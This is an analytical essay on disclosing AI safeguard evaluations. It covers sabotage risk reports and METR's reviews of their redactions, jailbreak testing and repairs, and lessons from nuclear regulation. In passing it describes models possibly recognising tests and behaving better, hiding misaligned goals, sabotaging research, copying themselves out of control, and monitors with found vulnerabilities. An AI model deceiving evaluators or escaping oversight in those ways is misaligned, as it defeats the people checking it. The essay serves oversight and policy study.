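Anthropic published its first report of this kind in October 2025, as practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety policy. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research or copying themselves out of the company's control.

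Early in 2026 Anthropic reached almost the same verdict on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It considered eight routes to a catastrophe, listed the obstacles to each, and estimated how much each obstacle would help. Its evidence came from simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of its use, and outside tests. Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version. METR read the full text and asked more than two dozen questions about it.

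METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) broke Anthropic's argument into 15 claims. METR agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four, and was uncertain about one, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It worried that the model could recognise a test and behave better during it. METR still accepted the overall verdict of "very low" risk, but would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It also criticised Anthropic for never indicating how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would point to dangerous goals. Without that, an outsider would struggle to show that the verdict was wrong.

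Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides the verdict into smaller ones, including some on the safeguards. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, hidden form of misalignment that affects everything they do. If one did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. For this danger, the company therefore relies more on its models not being misaligned in this way than on being able to stop one that is. The assessment mainly covers two models, one of which Anthropic identifies to outsiders only as "Model 2".

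Anthropic had also changed two of the thresholds it uses to judge its models, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the weapons threshold had become narrower because it now counts only a model's ability to replace scarce human experts. Readers therefore have to check the definitions before comparing the August verdict with an earlier one.

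Anthropic was fairly open about one failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic afterwards had another Claude model search the conversations for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people running deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The public cannot read the 62 transcripts but can see how large the search was and how much of it depended on a model's judgement.

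### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, uses a different kind of scale. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its system of risk levels. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

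The rating describes what Astra can do, so readers can infer from it how strong the safeguards need to be, but not how strong they are. OpenAI's judgement of their strength is implicit in its decision to release the model. In a companion post, OpenAI described the safeguards as layers: the model has learned to refuse harmful requests, automatic classifiers look for misuse, and the company searches for abuse after the event and tries to disrupt it. A developer has a reason not to be much more specific, because anyone who knew exactly what a classifier looks for could avoid it more easily.

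OpenAI (2026) also keeps a dated list of corrections to Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. On 22 September, for instance, it revised the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had run the test with the wrong settings. The list lets readers see when a published result has changed, but it doesn't disclose anything OpenAI had chosen to withhold.

### Outside tests of the safeguards

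Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test safeguards by trying to get past them. In September 2025 OpenAI said publicly that the UK institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. The public did not learn how serious the weaknesses were or get an overall grade for the safeguards.

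METR has tested another kind of safeguard, the systems that monitor AI agents working inside a company. According to METR's list of its work, one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and discovered "several novel vulnerabilities", which METR announced in March 2026. That October it announced a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The testers found "a number of" new vulnerabilities. These summaries don't show which company's monitoring is better, because a longer list of vulnerabilities might mean worse monitoring, or testers who had better access and more practice.

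### What the rules say about redaction

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that redacts must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

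"Necessary" is a demanding standard, but the developer is the first to judge whether a redaction meets it. Protecting trade secrets is a separate ground for redaction, so a company may remove a passage that would help a competitor even if it would be useless to an attacker. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models used internally, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

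The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 let developers publish their safety protocols with "appropriate redactions". The permitted reasons for redaction included protecting public safety, trade secrets, and the privacy of employees and customers. State officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. New York has since amended the Act to follow California's law more closely, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

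Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The EU's AI Office gets the fuller documents. Readers of a summary cannot easily see where something is missing, because omissions aren't marked as they are in a redacted document.

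Illinois's SB 315 will require audits starting in 2028. For now, the public evidence on whether redactions are fair comes mostly from reviewers the companies invited.

### METR's judgement of the redactions

For the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what it had removed. METR considered four things:

- the general nature and extent of the redactions
- whether it agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave for them
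- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions "justified on balance". Anthropic had removed fairly small passages about how it trains its models, how it filters their training data, and how one generation differs from the next, citing the danger of misuse and its commercial interests. METR agreed that the details would plausibly help competitors, and confirmed that the public version marked every cut.

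Two of the cuts mattered to METR's conclusions. One was an estimate of the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Claude Opus 4. The other concerned the differences between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to hide both but asked it to summarise them, and Anthropic added a note that it had shared this information with the reviewers. Readers still cannot check the estimate, but they know that METR's agreement partly depends on it.

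In March 2026 METR applied the same tests to the five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. It thought disclosure would have had some downside for Anthropic in each case without telling the public much more about the risk. However, it objected that one passage Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, that the "public safety" label on another should also have mentioned operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These objections did not change METR's view of the model, but they suggest that the reviewers had compared the labels with the hidden text, which ordinary readers could not do.

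METR has made shorter statements about other companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, except where noted, none of them redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, gave more detail in an online comment about an earlier evaluation of an OpenAI model. He listed what had been removed from the public version, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some wording from a checklist of assurances, and wrote that the cuts had not affected the conclusions or the tone. He thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a report of this kind, since METR had not intended it as formal oversight.

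### Evidence that was never in the report

A developer can also keep evidence private by leaving it out of the report from the start. METR's four tests do not cover such omissions. METR noted in the March review that Anthropic had given it information in private correspondence, and that METR had not judged whether this information belonged in the report.

Two relevant facts that Anthropic told METR are public because METR included them in its review. First, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for signs that they rewarded a model for seeking power, but the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of them. Staff then did a basic check of those environments and found nothing to suggest they were worse than the rest. Second, there were problems in an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious task without attracting attention, and the model's real score was probably lower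 than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments had errors nobody had caught.

A report from February 2026 is a better example, because it contained no redactions for METR to comment on. Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed the model met this threshold.

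METR saw the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it made several criticisms:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 percent and one who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
- Five employees had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them, but not the others, to clarify what they meant.
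- One of the five never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold, so Anthropic's sentence about the participants was inaccurate.
- The survey's title and wording told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which may have nudged them towards low answers.

Anthropic had disclosed the five higher answers in the model's system card, so a careful reader could have found part of the problem. The wording of the options and the missing reply were in the private material. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, in the months the model had been public, that it had automated a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the original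 report alone.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. It had the same powers over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report. Again it cut nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Its restraint is encouraging, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously, and outsiders could not detect that.

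### The heavily redacted assessment of November 2026

METR's next project is the most extreme case so far of a verdict published without its evidence, though it concerned Anthropic's research speed rather than its safeguards. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's summary of the information it could use, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 staff interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests because the material was too sensitive.

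METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it.

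METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on redacted evidence. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

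The missing evidence was also hard to interpret. METR found no significant obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, so other researchers, who might have read the data differently, cannot examine it themselves.

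Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. A technique that would speed up a competitor is valuable to Anthropic and possibly dangerous to everyone else, so redacting it can serve both commercial interests and safety. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic would have made the same cuts for safety alone.

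METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

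The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Besides judging the redactions, METR told the public that the published wording was too reassuring.

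### Embedded evaluators and auditors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The following month it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly equal to what its own risk assessment teams have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated news report that draws on Reuters, describes three tiers of access:

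| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic may give it more access later. Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face and working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business.

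The new terms give METR more freedom than its earlier reviews did, because Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It is less clear whether they would have prevented the heavy redactions of November. McCandlish described that assessment as separate from the embedded work. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can now request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. NDTV lists the same three categories as material METR will not see at all. Either way, if Anthropic interprets "model architecture" broadly enough to cover whatever makes its research faster, a future report could lose much of the evidence that was redacted in November.

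Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Those inspectors work for the government, but Anthropic chose METR and decides what it may see. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and that reports should disclose redactions and limits on access.

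Giving outsiders more access also creates more places where secrets can leak. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for some public AI models and had later probed its systems. METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

OpenAI has also promised to take embedded evaluators, but it has published less detail about its plans than Anthropic has. Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law by withholding documents from its auditor.

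In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that the field is ready for auditors. She points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report good results on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can work out proper standards, which they cannot do if everyone relies on private judgement.

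Her objection applies best to the broad verdicts. An auditor cannot certify that a risk is "very low" if experts do not agree on how to measure it. Narrower checks are already possible. METR found and reported that one of 16 employees had not answered Anthropic's question. This required access to the private survey material and permission to publish, but no new science.

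## What the nuclear record suggests for verdicts on AI safeguards

AI policy researchers often borrow from nuclear regulation, mostly to ask what powers a regulator should have. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews such work, including papers that treat the NRC as a possible blueprint for overseeing AI. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes letting a government agency demand information after an AI incident and order changes, as the NRC can. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on nuclear liability rules, among others, to propose how developers should document safety. Nobody seems to have compared the NRC's withheld security findings with published verdicts on AI safeguards, so any lesson from one for the other is an inference.

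### The testing behind a result

Outside testers of AI safeguards mostly look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its protections. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A label showing only whether testers had found one would have been the same for all of those systems, like the NRC's all-Green security indicator.

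The effort needed to break the safeguards was much more informative. The institute compared tests of two leading systems released six months apart. Both systems' safeguards failed. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but breaking the second took a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

The institute also found that progress could look fast or slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse it measured, because companies defend best against biological misuse. A developer could therefore improve its average result by testing more for biological misuse and less for other kinds. The NRC's totals have a similar weakness, since they depend on what inspectors check.

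Hours of testing can mislead too if readers don't know the method. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, gives an example. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a new defence had survived more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The next month the UK institute developed a stronger attack method, and in April it needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That model had different defences, so this does not show that Anthropic's result was wrong. But by February, anyone relying on the January figures needed to know that the testers had not used the new method.

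### Favourable verdicts and failed tests

The NRC has given Green ratings to exercises that the guards lost. Similarly, OpenAI described GPT-5.5 as having "our strongest set of safeguards to date", yet the UK institute's jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI was only comparing the safeguards with its own earlier ones.

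OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported that by early August someone had found a universal jailbreak that got the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's verdict may still have been right, since a jailbreak does not defeat every layer of protection. But readers could not tell from the word "sufficiently" how many failures OpenAI considered acceptable.

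Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an even clearer case. Soon after its release on 9 June 2026, US officials learned that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards by prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It then trained a new classifier to block the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because that verdict covers both versions, readers can't tell from it what the repair achieved.

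### Developers as their own graders

The NRC gives nuclear plants colour ratings on a single scale and can overrule the company, as it did at Vermont Yankee. AI developers usually grade reported jailbreaks themselves. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, complain that developers' criteria are unpublished and differ so much that one company's most serious category might hardly worry another. They also think companies have a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

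Both men have reported weaknesses to developers and been unhappy with the response, so they are not neutral. But the dispute over Fable 5 supports their complaint about criteria. According to CNAS, Anthropic called the weakness "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed that it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. The two sides had no agreed scale for judging how much the weakness mattered.

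In July Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, with five levels from "None" to "Critical". The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

Graders may raise the resulting level, for example if the developer cannot repair the weakness quickly, but they may not lower it. The NRC's rule is almost the opposite, since a lost exercise is always rated Green.

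The draft would still make ratings hard to compare over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but one with the same effect today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer's ratings could therefore become milder just because other companies' tools had improved.

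The developer has an interest in a mild grade, so it should publish more than the NRC did about its scale and how it reached each rating. It can do that without describing the jailbreak. But a duty to publish every reported weakness could make companies less willing to receive reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that fear of lawsuits already discourages companies from keeping records of their models' risks. And unlike a nuclear plant, which must let inspectors in, an AI company can often ignore an e-mailed report.

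### Whether repairs hold

UCS could argue for publishing nuclear findings because plants had to correct or compensate for them immediately. AI developers give no such general guarantee, and their responses to findings have varied.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two different kinds of repair. The first followed an attack in which CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with a way of hijacking ChatGPT Agent, and which worked about half the time. In the second, from May until August, the UK institute tested protections against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested them again. The table adds three later cases.

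| Weakness | Response | Evidence that the repair held | Account from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Repaired within one business day | No retest result given | OpenAI |
| Biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | About three months of tests and repairs | Universal jailbreaks became harder to find, but remained possible | OpenAI |
| Universal jailbreak reported to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), October 2025 | An automated reply | No known repair | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
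| Universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Several updates | The UK institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem | The Decoder |
| Technique reported for Fable 5, June 2026 | New classifier within 18 days of the export controls | Blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases | Anthropic |

Five cases are too few to give a typical repair time, but they show that "fixed" can mean several things. The figure for Fable 5 covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier stops variations on it. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so the company has a reason to relax it later.

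Experts disagree about how thorough such repairs can be. CNAS argues that a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from examples, and that no set of examples will make that boundary perfect. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If they are right, developers could safely describe old jailbreaks much sooner, but if Google is right, a description of a repaired jailbreak might still help somebody find a working variation.

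Weaknesses can also affect more than one model. The NRC can privately warn other plants about a shared fault, but AI researchers cannot always warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the confidentiality terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for biological jailbreaks leave unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak may also tell another affected developer. Anthropic's terms cover even weaknesses that have been fixed. Such terms can therefore keep a weakness from the people who need to repair it, which the NRC's secrecy was not meant to do.

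Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may warn other developers, and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure after the Fable 5 dispute. That is plausible, but publishing weaknesses is also more useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can repair their own software.

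Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. The UK institute points out that a developer can't repair copies it no longer controls. If a jailbreak also worked on an open-weight model, developers who followed the NRC staff's 2008 criteria and waited until it was fixed everywhere might never be able to publish it.

All this favours keeping jailbreak techniques secret for longer than the details of most nuclear findings. It also makes it more important to publish the status of repairs, since readers cannot assume that anything was repaired. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that a system card should list the security and safety issues fixed in that version, each with a reference number. Readers would also need to know how many issues remained unfixed.

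### Cheap and repeatable attacks

Testers can attack one AI safeguard thousands of times, so their success rates are much more informative than the NRC's count of one or two lost exercises a year. This is a good reason to publish the number of attempts and failures.

Attackers can repeat their attempts too. If a safeguard blocks 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may ban the account long before then. By the end of the UK institute's work with OpenAI, finding a universal jailbreak set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. The testers could continue because OpenAI had switched off its bans for them. A success rate should therefore be reported with the number of attempts an ordinary user could make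 before losing access.

A working jailbreak is more dangerous to publish than a nuclear inspection finding because it is easier to use. An attacker who reads about a broken alarm still has to travel to the plant, get past everything else and risk being shot, but a jailbreak may work the same evening from anywhere. There is less reason to hide an AI model's overall rating, since anyone with an account can test the model's safeguards, while nobody can rehearse an attack on a nuclear plant to find out how good its guards are. In the UK institute's tests, basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Hiding a poor rating for such a system would keep the information mainly from customers and policymakers.

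### Models that change within months

A nuclear plant operates for decades, so a finding from two years ago still concerns the same site and perhaps the same managers. Safeguards on AI models change much faster. Two months after Fable 5's release, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced how often biology questions sent users to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Fewer false alarms don't necessarily mean weaker protection, but a test from June no longer described the safeguards in use in August.

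In June, Anthropic trained a classifier to stop Amazon's method of making Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described a successor that users are permitted to use to discover vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. So within three months, at least part of what had counted as getting past the safeguards was permitted. Anyone comparing the two models' jailbreak totals would need to know that the rules had changed.

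Safeguard failures also become more dangerous as models become more capable. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* describes a simulated company network that the UK institute had spent five months building. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The institute tested the models without their public cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show how well those safeguards work. But a safeguard failure rate that was tolerable for the older model may be too high for the newer one.

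Publication therefore has to be quick. If it took eighteen months, as it could for the NRC's 2008 exercises, a report published in December 2026 would describe AI safeguards from June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. Publishing the techniques themselves is less urgent, and because they can still do harm after a model is retired, the developer would first have to check that they fail on the model's successor.

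### One invented test, reported in three ways

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of information about safeguards that a company could give evaluators. The lowest is a general list of protections and types of incident. The next adds measures of how well the filters perform and some details of how they work. The highest can include the filters' exact settings and training data, which could help attackers if they leaked. The public needs less technical detail than evaluators do, but a public report can also come in three versions.

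In a hypothetical example, a government institute tests a model called Larch 3 for protection against biological misuse. The bare verdict reads, "Independent experts found Larch 3's safeguards strong."

A middle version would add four things:

- **Scale.** The more serious weakness is "Medium", the third of five published levels.
- **Testing effort.** Six experts spent 400 hours on version 3.1 in March, with account bans switched off.
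- **Outcomes.** They found two universal jailbreaks, one after 9 hours and the other after 140.
- **Correction.** The developer repaired the first in April. In a retest, none of 500 repeats got through, but 12 of 300 variations did. The second has only a temporary fix, and the institute will test it again in May.

The full version would also contain the prompts, the model's answers, the reason each filter failed and the design of the repair.

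| Version | What a policymaker learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Somebody tested the model and was satisfied | Almost nothing |
| Middle version | The repair is incomplete, and one weakness has only a temporary fix | A jailbreak is possible, and experts found one in 9 hours |
| Full version | Whether the rating and the retest were fair, if experts can check them | Two methods to copy or adapt, including one without a permanent repair |

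The policymaker could not tell from the bare verdict whether the testing took 400 hours or one afternoon. With the middle version, she can see that 4 percent of the variations still worked, ask the developer why, and demand the result of the May retest. If other developers use the same scale and similar testers, she can also compare their models. The full version would let independent experts challenge the institute's judgement, but she could get the same benefit by giving it to a few cleared reviewers.

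### The objection to the middle version

The middle version may show attackers where to look, as the NRC feared colour ratings would, and in one way the danger is greater for AI. If five developers published such reports, an attacker could choose the model that experts had broken fastest and switch to it with almost no effort. He could also infer from the line about the second jailbreak that persistence might work. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) similarly warned that premature publication can draw malicious people's attention to what a model can do.

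The UK institute has found a jailbreak for every system it tested, so disclosing that one exists reveals little. The number of hours it took to find is more useful to an attacker, although he would probably need longer because the institute's experts often have inside information and immunity from bans. The institute published a comparison of two systems, one that took 10 minutes to jailbreak and one that took seven hours, without naming them. Withholding the names protects the systems, but it makes the comparison useless to a policymaker who has to decide about one company.

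Publishing the numbers after a short delay would be better than leaving them out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how often jailbreaks occur in each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take, once developers have had time to act. Cybersecurity researchers traditionally waited a few months before publishing. That is too long for models like Fable 5, which had a successor in under three months. A 30-day delay would have covered the 18 days between the export controls and Anthropic's announcement of its repair.

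Every report would need the same delay, or readers could take a missing one as a warning, as with the NRC's cover letters. If every developer's figures appeared 30 days after testing, readers could infer nothing about a particular model from the delay. Government officials could see the results immediately. The public report would include the number of unrepaired weaknesses, without describing them, so a developer could not keep a bad result private by putting off the repair.
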